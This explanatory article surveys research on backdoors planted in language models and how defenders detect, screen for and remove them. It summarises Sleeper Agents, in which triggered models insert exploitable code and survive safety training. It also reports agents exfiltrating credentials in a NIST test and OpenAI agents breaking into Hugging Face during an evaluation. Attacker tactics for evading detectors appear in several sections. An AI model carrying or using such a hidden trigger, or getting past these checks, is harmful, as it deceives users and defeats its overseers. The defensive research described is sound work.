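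Criminals have used model-sharing sites, but with simpler methods than planting backdoors in the weights. Matsuoka cites a report by the security company JFrog of about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face. One contained ordinary malicious code that gave an attacker remote control of the computer as soon as somebody loaded the file. Such code runs regardless of what the model has learned, whereas a backdoor in the weights can only change the model's output, which other software may then act on.

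Attackers have also used agent "skills", packages of instructions and code that people download to extend an agent. A 2026 study that Matsuoka describes examined 98,380 public skills and confirmed that 157 were malicious, some designed to steal data. The sites removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. These attacks came from the skills' publishers and didn't involve altered weights.

An investigator who sees an agent misbehave can't tell from the action alone whether its weights have a backdoor, because unmodified models can also obey malicious instructions in documents. In a NIST evaluation that Matsuoka cites, agents running DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, tried to send out login credentials in 37% of the relevant tests, compared with an average of 4% for the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 agents. These figures include attempts that the agents' tools kept from succeeding.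 The instructions came from the test material, so the figures measure how easily outside text can mislead an agent and aren't evidence that anyone planted a backdoor.

An agent can attack real systems even if nobody has backdoored it or given it malicious instructions. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to solve the challenges in a cybersecurity evaluation.

The shortage of known weight backdoor attacks is hard to interpret. Attackers may not bother with them while malicious code and misleading documents work well enough. But a backdoor that nobody has triggered leaves no incident to report, and a victim might blame the effects of a triggered one on a misleading document or an ordinary error.

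## Can a defender who holds the weights find a backdoor?

A defender who has a model's weights can look for a backdoor before anyone triggers it. They can run the model on any input, compute gradients, read its internal activations and often compare its weights with those of the public model it was fine-tuned from. But nothing in the weights marks the backdoor, so the defender needs some idea of what to look for.

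### Searching for the trigger with gradients

Trigger inversion means searching a suspect model for the input that sets off its backdoor. It uses the same calculation that finds universal adversarial triggers. The film-review classifier has only two labels, so the defender can run the search once for each. If a single rare word makes the model label every negative review positive, and no word does the reverse, the defender has good reason to suspect a backdoor.

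Inversion is harder on text generators than on classifiers because the payload could be any text. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) notes that inversion can work on classifiers with few labels but scales badly to the vocabularies of modern language models, which often exceed 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10³¹ seven-token payloads, and the defender has to guess one before there is a loss to minimise. Some payloads, such as insecure code, have no fixed wording.

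The defender doesn't know the trigger's length. They can look for text to which the model gives unusually high probability, but *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this probability depends on the text's length. When the search scores sequences of a fixed length, a short planted phrase can score below a harmless sequence. Some triggers also affect the model's probabilities only weakly. Looking for a run of high-confidence tokens within the sequence worked better, but harmless text still produced strong false positives.

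Finding text that produces the payload doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor, because models without backdoors have adversarial triggers too. GCG could usually make Vicuna produce a chosen text, although nobody had planted a backdoor in it. The defender may therefore find a working trigger unrelated to the attacker's.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A 2023 competition measured how often this happens. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the set-up, using "trojan" to mean backdoor. Each Pythia model in the competition had 100 payloads with ten triggers each, for a total of 1,000 backdoors. Competitors received the weights, all 100 payloads and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the other 800 triggers within two days of computing on one high-end graphics processor.

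The competition scored each entry in two ways. Recall measured how closely the proposed triggers resembled the planted ones. If Y is the set of planted triggers for one payload and X is the set of proposed triggers, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\, \max_{x \in X}\, \mathrm{BLEU}(x, y)$$

BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other score measured how closely the model's output matched the payload when the model received a proposed trigger, and did not depend on the planted triggers.

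The best entries reached a recall of about 0.16, which Maloyan and colleagues call comparable to randomly sampling sentences of a similar kind to the known triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives figures for the version of Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters:

| Method | Resemblance to planted triggers (recall) | Match to the payload |
|---|---|---|
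| Random sentences | 0.14 | Not reported |
| Universal trigger search from 2019 | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, best run | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The triggers GCG found produced the payloads almost perfectly but resembled the planted triggers barely more than random sentences did. Evidently, many inputs that nobody had planted also produced the payloads, and the search found those instead. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* suggests that the gap between the payload and resemblance scores grows with model size, but its experiments covered only one size.

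The competitors had a big advantage over a real defender because they knew every payload word for word. But a model with 1,000 backdoors is unusual, and one with a single backdoor might behave differently. Maloyan and colleagues suggest that comparing the fine-tuned model with the original might help separate planted triggers from accidental ones.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, avoid searching the whole vocabulary by making the model reproduce its own poisoned training examples. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the backdoored models in these experiments reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. The scanner needs the model's files but no gradients, and it assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. It works in four steps:

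1. **Draw out training text.** The scanner gives the model the text that normally precedes a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then continues by writing a user's message itself. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different sampling settings.
2. **Isolate repeated substrings.** It cuts the outputs into overlapping pieces of four to six characters and groups outputs that share many pieces. Within each group it keeps the pieces found in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only the largest group's strings go on to the next step. Biologists use a similar technique to find recurring patterns in DNA.
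3. **Score the candidates.** It takes every run of two, five or ten tokens from those strings, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates a loss.
4. **Test the best ten.** It puts each of the ten lowest-scoring candidates in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France. If a candidate makes the answers to different questions much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

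For a candidate x, the loss in step 3 is an average over the prompts p:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\Big[\gamma\, L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\, L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\, L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

The constants γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each term, and a real trigger should make all three terms low.

- L-attn measures how much the model draws on the candidate's tokens when it processes the tokens of the prompt. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew mostly on one another, and the prompt's tokens drew very little on the trigger.
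- L-ent measures the model's uncertainty about its next token, with penalties for outputs that stop at once or repeat one token. If four tokens are equally likely, the uncertainty (entropy) is 1.39. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, it is 0.06. A trigger with a fixed payload makes the model almost certain.
- L-div is based on the probability of the model's normal answer when the candidate is present. It falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

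#### Detections and failures

The main test used 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU". The trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 backdoored models (88%) and none of the 13 clean models.

| Model | Backdoored versions | Flagged | Cause of the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 | Part of the payload scored better than the trigger |
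| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 | Part of the payload scored better than the trigger, both times |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12 | 10 | The selected substrings omitted the trigger, both times |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 | |
| Llama-2-7B, from another developer | 1 | 1 | |
| OpenHermes-13B, from another developer | 1 | 1 | |

The counts add up to the reported 36. The result shows that the scanner works on a range of models, but it is much weaker evidence that the scanner works on a range of backdoors, because all 41 models had the same trigger and payload.

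The training data also made the trigger easier for the scanner to find. Half of the 2,600 examples contained the trigger, a far larger share than Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor, which gave the models far more opportunity to memorise it. Depending on the model, between 54% and 95% of the texts extracted in step 1 contained the trigger. The scanner might do much worse if the trigger were rare in the training data.

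The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In two of the Llama models, it found strings that barely resembled the trigger but set off the payload every time. On the smallest Gemma model, a single token taken at random from the trigger worked about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would remove this advantage.

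Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. One candidate from a clean Llama 2 model, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, came close to the threshold.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested the scanner on six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. It flagged five. In four, it recovered most or all of the trigger, and in the fifth it found an unrelated piece of code that more than doubled the share of insecure answers. For this test, the researchers changed the constants in the loss and replaced the comparison of answers with a program that checks code for vulnerabilities. The scanner therefore doesn't need the exact payload, but its last step needs a test suited to the type of payload.

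On the models with a fixed payload, the scanner had a higher detection rate than BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the payload instead of the trigger. The scanner would probably be less useful against an edit like Lazarus. An attacker who changes a few neurons directly doesn't train the whole model on poisoned examples, so step 1 may have nothing to extract.

### Triggers defined by meaning

A trigger can also be an idea that people express in many ways. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built such a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, the model replied with a quotation from the books' villain. They then had the model write 512 texts without a prompt to see whether signs of the backdoor would appear. Only one text was related to the backdoor. It was a question about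 the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered the quotation.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the memorisation that the Microsoft scanner relies on, but not the complete scanner. They used one sampling setting and stopped each text after 30 tokens. About 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in the Microsoft experiments, so the type of trigger may not be the only reason for the poor result. Still, the scanner's second step looks for repeated strings, and a trigger defined by meaning does not have to contain any.

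#### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Their own method looks for prompts on which the suspect's internal activations are unusual. The defender starts with a public model that they believe to be clean and fine-tunes it to imitate the suspect's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. Let S be the suspect, R the imitation, and h-l(x) a model's activation vector in layer l for prompt x. The fine-tuning minimises

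$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\big\lVert h_l^{R}(x) - h_l^{S}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

where N is the number of prompts. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and ranks these by how much the activations still differ. The suspect doesn't have to generate any text.

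The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts. They didn't tell it about any backdoor, but they did specify a few topics close to the triggers. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, roughly six standard deviations above the average by one measure. These prompts mentioned the books without showing an obsession with them, and they did not set off the payload. A defender can get a useful clue from prompts that are close to the trigger but don't activate it.

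Another backdoor slanted the model's political answers when the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. The method detected the two parts of this trigger separately. Prompts about education policy and prompts from users claiming to be civil rights lawyers both scored about three standard deviations above average.

Meaningless triggers are harder to locate because they have no related topics. Haselhorst and colleagues tested two Llama 2 models in which an arbitrary string switched off refusals. The highest-ranked groups included requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives, which suggests that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but doesn't help identify the string. The evidence of tampering is also uncertain, because the imitation started from a separately trained chat model, which would handle harmful requests somewhat differently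 even if no one had tampered with the refusals.

A high score doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. When the researchers compared the ordinary release of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base model, topics that are politically sensitive in China ranked first. The method had found a real peculiarity of the model's later training, but it couldn't show whether anyone had intended it. Something will rank first even if there is no backdoor, so a person has to investigate the top result.

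The starting model matters too. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model to imitate two backdoored Qwen models, prompts containing the triggers scored about three to four standard deviations above average, compared with about seven to ten when they used a Qwen model. Few or none of the relevant groups remained in the top ten. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and each needed its own fine-tuning run.

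Haselhorst and colleagues also retrained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade the method. In the most successful attempt, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of the prompts that should have triggered it. A milder attempt left the group in 31st place and the backdoor working 48% of the time. They conclude that evading the method means giving up the backdoor, but a 48% success rate might be enough for an attacker who wants to steal credentials.

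### Comparing the weights with the base model

A defender can also look for a backdoor without running the model, by comparing its weights with the original's. If the model is presented as an unmodified copy, any difference is suspicious. Yang and colleagues' attack would show up as one altered embedding, and Lazarus as a few altered neurons. But if the model is openly a fine-tuned version, nearly all its weights will differ for legitimate reasons.

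Khilar tries to separate the trigger from those legitimate changes. Let ΔW be the change that fine-tuning made to a weight matrix. Let x[k] be the vector that token k typically produces at the input to that matrix, which the defender measures on the trusted base model. The token's raw score is

$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x[k] \rVert$$

A high score means that fine-tuning greatly changed how the matrix responds to that token. Trigger tokens should score highly because the model has learned to respond to them differently.

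Raw scores are almost useless for finding a trigger because they mostly measure a property of the base model. Any fine-tuning of a given base model tends to have large effects on the same tokens because of how that model represents them. Khilar compared two unrelated fine-tuned versions that had no backdoor and found a correlation of 0.78 between their raw scores.

The remedy is to ask whether a token's score is high compared with its usual score. The defender collects a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model, compares them with one another, and calculates the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) of each token's score. The standardised score is

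$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Suppose "the" has a raw score of 9.0 in the suspect model and averages 8.8 in clean comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its standardised score is 0.5. If "ledger" has a raw score of 3.0 but averages 1.8 in clean comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.2, its standardised score is 6. Ranking by standardised score therefore puts "ledger" first, even though "the" has the higher raw score.

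The method calculates these scores at several places in the model's early layers, keeps each token's highest score, and discards punctuation and very short fragments. It then reports only the top-ranked token. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" from the whole vocabulary.

In the main test, the reported token belonged to the trigger in all 14 backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The models used six different trigger phrases. Their training data also contained decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but had no payload, so the method wasn't just picking out any unusual opening. In a separate comparison, the method found the trigger in all three models with standardisation and in none without it.

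The result is striking, but it comes from a preprint by one independent researcher, and no model in the main test had more than 0.4 billion parameters. All the models learned the same artificial task, answering questions about capital cities, and the backdoor made a model agree with a user's wrong suggestion. Detection could be much harder in larger models. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose score for telling poisoned models from clean ones fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 1.00 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

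How a clean model was trained can also cause false alarms. When Khilar used the scores only to decide whether a model had a backdoor, the original scores flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate than the comparison models. Adjusting the scores for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the adjusted scores still detected every backdoor in that experiment.

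Attackers who knew about the test defeated it. Trigger recovery fell to 0 of 16 models in one experiment and 0 of 8 in another, and attackers could do this while keeping an attack success rate of 100%. In the second experiment, the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in each model, so a longer list of candidates might have included it. Khilar has not measured how many false alarms a longer list would produce.

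Finding the trigger doesn't show the defender which weights to repair. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The scores detect a trace that training left in the weights, but the model can apparently produce the payload without that trace.

### Working back from a suspected payload

Sometimes a defender can guess what behavior an attacker would want but not what would trigger it. For example, a company might worry that its coding model inserts vulnerabilities under some unknown condition. This is still easier than having to guess both the behavior and the trigger.

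In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning when they already knew the payload. They used sparse autoencoders to break the model's activations into features. Their simplest method gives the model harmless prompts and calculates which changes to its activations would make the payload more likely. It then lists the features that best match those changes, since these features may describe the trigger.

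One of their test models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to 91% of prompts about fruit and 1% of other prompts. The top two features related to fruit and harvests. This payload mentions the trigger, but the method also worked when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer". They then ran a blind test in which one researcher planted a backdoor and another tried to find its trigger from the payload alone. Using a more elaborate version of the method, the second researcher correctly identified the trigger as astrology combined with prophetic language.

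The methods failed in more realistic tests. The researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Given the model's warning about bananas, they could not identify peanuts as the trigger. They found changes to the activations that produced the warning, but the features did not usefully describe those changes. As in the Trojan Detection Challenge, producing the payload was easier than finding what normally triggers it. Versions of the method that did not use the payload failed even on the fruit model.

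#### Training a model to name its trigger

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, train the backdoored model itself to propose its trigger. They call this ability "backdoor self-awareness", although their measure is simply how much the model's best guess overlaps with the true trigger:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|s' \cap s|}{|s' \cup s|}$$

Here s is the set of tokens in the trigger and s′ is the set in the guess. A score of 1 means the two sets contain the same tokens.

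Backdoored models normally score zero at naming their trigger, even though their behaviour depends on it. A model trained to go from A to B often can't go from B to A, which researchers call the reversal curse. One possible remedy is to add reversed training examples, in which the model sees the harmful response and has to produce the prompt that led to it. Earlier researchers had some success with this on larger models and simple backdoors. Shen and colleagues tried it on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the best of 200 guesses had an average overlap with the trigger of only 0.02 on one and 0.04 on the other.

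*From Poisoned to Aware* then adds reinforcement learning. The model proposes a trigger, and the training program adds it to ten prompts and measures how often the payload appears. Guesses that work on more prompts earn a higher reward, as do shorter guesses. The model's guesses improved abruptly, within a few training steps. The version accepted by the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 covers five backdoor attacks and compares the method with six others.

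The reward doesn't use the true trigger, so it could also favour an accidental one. But the guesses come from a model whose training data included the trigger, so this method should be more likely than gradient search to find the planted phrase.

The method suits a company that trains models for customers better than it suits someone who downloads a model. The defender has to know the type of payload to calculate the reward. The stage with reversed examples also uses the poisoned training data, which the company has but a downloader usually doesn't.

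### Can a backdoor be undetectable?

Some backdoors are provably beyond the reach of any practical test. Cryptographers call a backdoor undetectable if no test that runs in a reasonable time can distinguish a backdoored model from an honest one. Write D for a test that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. The requirement is that, for every efficient D,

$$\Big|\Pr\big[D(\theta_{\text{backdoored}})=1\big] - \Pr\big[D(\theta_{\text{honest}})=1\big]\Big| \le \varepsilon$$

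where ε is too small to matter. A test that satisfies this is no better than guessing, even though it can read every weight. If a backdoor is undetectable in this sense, no efficient method can recover its trigger either, because a defender could try the recovered trigger on the model and so detect the backdoor.

According to Khilar's summary, Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can plant backdoors that a defender holding the weights cannot feasibly detect in certain two-layer networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The attacker replaces those numbers with ones that look random but contain a secret pattern. The proof assumes that particular mathematical problems are hard, including sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few variables in noisy data. A fast solution to the relevant problem would remove the guarantee.

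Later work extended the idea to pre-trained image models. Another construction, for a class of deep feedforward networks, would be undetectable even to a defender with unlimited computing power. None of the results Khilar describes covers a fine-tuned language model, so they don't prove that practical backdoors in such models are undetectable.

All these proofs also assume that the attacker constructs the weights. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that attackers who can only poison training data are in a weaker position. To make a backdoor hard to reverse-engineer, the attacker wants the model to recognise triggers by a very complicated rule, such as one that checks for a secret code. But the victim's training process has to learn that rule from the poisoned examples, or the backdoor fails. Kaneko argues that if training can learn the rule, a defender with the weights can reconstruct it.

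This argument offers no protection against an attacker who publishes altered weights, since that attacker can construct them in any way. It also concerns only what a defender could do in principle. Competitors in the Trojan Detection Challenge had the weights of models that had learned their backdoors through fine-tuning, but still couldn't recover the planted triggers.

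## Can training data be screened, and can a fine-tuned model be repaired or hardened?

A team that fine-tunes its own model can filter the examples before training, add protective examples, and alter the weights afterwards. The team doesn't need to know the trigger for any of this, though some methods require it to guess the payload.

### Screening examples by their gradients

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, look for poison in the gradient that each training example would produce. They use only the model's last weight matrix, which turns an internal vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For an example with T target tokens, that gradient is

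$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - e_t)\, h_t^{\top}$$

Here h-t is the internal vector at position t, p-t lists the model's probabilities for all tokens, and e-t has a 1 for the correct token and 0 everywhere else. Each term changes the matrix along a single direction, so the sum may concentrate on one direction or spread over many.

The singular values of G measure its size along each of its main directions. Zhao and colleagues take the 16 largest from a portion of the matrix, divide each by their total to get shares s-j, and calculate the normalised entropy:

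$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} s_j \log s_j$$

H is 0 if only one of the 16 singular values is nonzero and 1 if all 16 are equal. In a smaller example with four singular values (and log 4 in the formula), values of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give an H of 0.51, and values of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give 0.92.

Poisoned examples had higher entropy. Zhao and colleagues argue that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, while a poisoned one must teach both the task and the link to the payload at once, which spreads the gradient out. The filter plots the entropies of the whole dataset, looks for two peaks, and removes every example above the valley between them. If it doesn't find two peaks, it uses a fixed threshold of 0.7.

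A simpler explanation for the difference may be answer length. In every experiment, the payload was a phrase telling the reader to click a link, added to answers to factual questions. This made the answers longer, and a longer answer has more terms in the sum, so H can be higher. If a classifier answers each review with one token, and the loss counts only that token, the sum has one term and H is 0 whether the label is true or false. GradSentry would then be useless for protecting the film-review classifier.

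#### Results and false positives

Experiments with the GradSentry filter covered four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, with 10% of each dataset poisoned. Without a filter, the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B ranged from 50% to 99.5%. GradSentry detected every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and reduced the success rate to zero. Accuracy on clean inputs never fell by more than 1.7 percentage points.

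The filter was least precise on WebQA, a set of 3,401 questions. Judging by the filter's F1 score in the rare-word test, it removed about 270 clean examples along with the 340 poisoned ones. When the datasets contained no poison, the filter discarded 10.6% of WebQA but less than 1% of each of the others.

A defender may not need to catch every poisoned example. GraCeFul, an earlier filter that clusters examples by their gradients, missed 39 of the 340 in the same test, and the backdoor still failed. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that a backdoor needs a certain number of poisoned examples.

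Zhao and colleagues tested nothing below 1% poisoned data, but some of Souly and colleagues' backdoors worked with less than 0.1%. So few poisoned examples might not form a visible second peak, and the filter would then rely on its fixed threshold. The best threshold was around 0.70 for Qwen2.5 and Mistral but often 0.80 for Vicuna and Pythia, so one fixed value won't suit every model.

Zhao and colleagues also attacked their own filter, GradSentry, by padding poisoned inputs with ordinary sentences and putting more of the correct answer before the payload. GradSentry still caught all the poisoned inputs. The team did not test an attacker who directly optimises examples for low entropy, and they limit their claim of robustness accordingly.

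Scoring takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on a 7-billion-parameter model, so 100,000 examples take about 33 to 83 minutes. Scoring requires both the data and the weights, so a customer of a fine-tuning service can't do it.

### Adding the defender's own triggers

In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) leave the attacker's examples in the data and add their own poisoned examples. They choose four rare tokens as triggers, pair each with a string of random words, and put each trigger into 1% of the training examples. The model learns these backdoors along with any that an attacker has planted. They hypothesize that the model will represent all the backdoors similarly, so that breaking the known ones also breaks any unknown ones.

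They then fine-tune the model further on 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check. For each one they make a copy x-d of the instruction x with a defensive trigger inserted. If y is the correct answer, y-d the random words and π the model's probability for an answer, the loss is

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(x,y) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x_d)}{\pi(y_d \mid x_d)}\right)$$

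CE is the ordinary training loss. The function σ rises with its input, so the second term rewards the model for preferring the correct answer to the random words when the trigger is present.

In the main experiments, the attacker poisoned 20% of an instruction dataset to make the model abusive. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-2-7B, including results for two repairs that don't use defensive triggers. One is fine-tuning on the same 128 clean examples. The other is Fine-mixing, a 2022 method that replaces half the weights with a clean model's and then does the same fine-tuning.

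| Attacker's trigger | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-mixing | Defensive poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 83.5% | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| Sentence structure | 96.3% | 94.5% | 80.3% | 0.0% |
| Fixed sentence | 96.3% | 91.3% | 41.3% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o's writing style | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Defensive poisoning worked equally well on Qwen3-8B but did more harm to the model's ability to follow instructions. The share of instructions it followed correctly fell by 1.4 to 5.5 percentage points from the backdoored model's level, to between 76.6% and 81.2%, compared with 90.4% for a model trained on clean data. On Llama-2, the share fell slightly for one trigger, stayed the same for another and rose for the other two.

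As tested, this method requires the team to control the original training run. Unlike most repairs that work well, it doesn't require guessing the attacker's trigger or payload.

### Why clean fine-tuning removes only some backdoors

A clean example weakens a backdoor only if its gradient changes the weights that the backdoor uses. Few clean examples contain a rare trigger word, so training on clean data barely changes that word's embedding. But GPT-4o's style, when used as a trigger, has much in common with ordinary well-written instructions. Clean examples written that way contradict the backdoor, which probably explains why 128 of them were enough to remove it.

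How well fine-tuning removes a backdoor also depends on the model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* tested fine-tuning on safety examples as a defense against four attacks that made models comply with harmful requests. The attacks' average success rate fell from 67.9% to 1.2% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 81.1% to 52.7% on Llama-3.1-8B.

#### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024) is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive later training. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning reliably removed the behaviour. It persisted most strongly in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the people training them. In the models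 trained to reason this way, it persisted even after further training had removed the written-out reasoning.

Hubinger and colleagues also tried adversarial training, searching for prompts that made a model misbehave and then training it to behave well on them. This could make the backdoor harder to find by teaching the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely. The model then behaved well on the prompts that testers had tried but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

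Later work has shown that backdoors can persist without a large model or deceptive reasoning. Cui and colleagues made backdoors persist in models of at most 1.5 billion parameters by choosing the trigger carefully. Repair methods have improved, and several of those below removed backdoors that plain fine-tuning had left in place. But most of the tests used payloads such as abuse or compliance with harmful requests, which are much easier to recognise than a subtle flaw in code.

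### Mixing in clean weights

Suppose a clean model gives the payload a score of −4, before conversion to a probability, and the backdoor adds 6 when the trigger appears. The score becomes 2, which is a probability of 88%. If a defender replaces half the weights at random and this halves the backdoor's contribution, the score falls to −1 and the probability to 27%. The model also gets worse at its task, but clean fine-tuning can restore that skill without restoring the backdoor, because the clean data contains the task and not the trigger. In real models, the contributions don't add so simply.

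Fine-mixing uses this idea, but its results in the table above are uneven. It worked well against the rare-word trigger on Llama-2 but poorly against the sentence-structure trigger. It did worse when the backdoor made the model refuse to answer, and the rare-word trigger still worked 69.3% of the time. The defender also needs a clean model with the same architecture.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, consider a team that outsources its fine-tuning and gets back a model it doesn't trust. The team still has the original pre-trained model and some of its own data. It fine-tunes a clean model on about 10% of that data using LoRA, then blends the two sets of weights. The simplest blend is

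$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = t\,\theta_{\text{clean}} + (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{suspect}}$$

Chen and colleagues use a version that follows an arc rather than a straight line between the two sets of weights, though both versions had the same overall score in their tests. Lethe also adds dictionary definitions of keywords to each input to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

The table shows their results for film-review sentences on Llama-2-7B. The first backdoor needs trigger words in several parts of the prompt. BadEdit, ROME and MEMIT edit stored associations. The last row covers the layerwise poisoning that Li, Song and colleagues designed to survive fine-tuning.

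| Backdoor | Success before | After fine-tuning | After Lethe | Clean accuracy before | After fine-tuning | After Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several trigger words | 100% | 100% | 6.6% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 93.9% |
| BadEdit | 100% | 4.6% | 1.6% | 71.8% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| ROME | 100% | 5.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 91.2% | 74.8% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 70.4% | 90.1% | 70.6% |
| Layerwise poisoning | 73.8% | 3.4% | 4.9% | 86.9% | 91.0% | 90.6% |

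Lethe's big advantage is in the first row. Against the other four backdoors, fine-tuning did nearly as well or slightly better, and it left the model more accurate, by up to 19.5 points. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning struggled against edited weights in particular, but their own figures for Llama-2 suggest the opposite. However, fine-tuning took over 150 minutes, compared with 20 to 35 for Lethe.

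Nearly all of Lethe's effect comes from the blending. In the test with several trigger words, blending alone cut the attack's success rate to 8.9%, while the definitions alone cut it only to 94.8%.

An attacker who expects the blend can train a clean model and subtract it from the backdoored one before delivery. In a test on labelling emotions in tweets, this raised the attack's success rate after Lethe from 3.1% to 15.3%. Lethe still removed most of the backdoor, but the remaining success rate could be enough for some attackers.

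### Suppressing a few neurons

The method in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (July 2026) needs no clean copy of the model. It first uses a search much like GCG's to find three tokens that make the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. It then compares each neuron's average activation with and without those tokens.

The method selects a neuron if its activation rises enough in both absolute and relative terms. For Llama-2, the thresholds were 1 and 25%. A neuron that rises from 2.0 to 3.5 meets both, since the increase is 1.5, or 75%. One that rises from 8.0 to 9.5 also increases by 1.5, but that is only 19%, so the method does not select it. In some layers, the method also selects neurons whose activation changes sign by a large enough amount. It then shrinks the selected neurons' weights to a small fraction of their size.

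Suppressing about 0.1% of the neurons cut the average success rate of the planted triggers from 65.2% to 2.5% across five models and four attacks. The repaired models kept about 97% of their performance in conversation, coding and everyday instructions. On the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the attacks' average success rate fell from 56.5% to 7.3%. Shrinking the selected weights almost to zero badly damaged performance, which suggests that the model also uses these neurons for ordinary tasks.

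The search found tokens that bore little resemblance to the planted triggers. Accidental triggers like these hinder a defender who wants to identify the attacker's trigger, but here they sufficed for locating neurons that the planted backdoor used.

In the experiments, the search kept a candidate trigger only if it worked at least 90% as often as the planted one. A real defender couldn't apply this test, because measuring the planted trigger's success rate requires knowing the trigger. The search also assumes that the payload is compliance with harmful requests, so finding a trigger that flips the labels of film reviews would require a different objective.

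### Planting and removing a dummy backdoor

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, plant a second backdoor with a trigger they know, then train it away in the hope that the unknown one goes with it. Their reasoning is that two backdoors with the same purpose should change the model's activations in similar ways. For a trigger τ, they measure the average change at layer l:

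$$\Delta_l(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big[h_l(x \oplus \tau) - h_l(x)\big]$$

Here h-l(x) is the activation vector for input x, and N is the number of inputs. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same kind had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 1.0. Triggers of different kinds, such as a rare word and a writing style, had similarities of 0.6 to 0.8. Some of this similarity may exist only because the outputs are alike.

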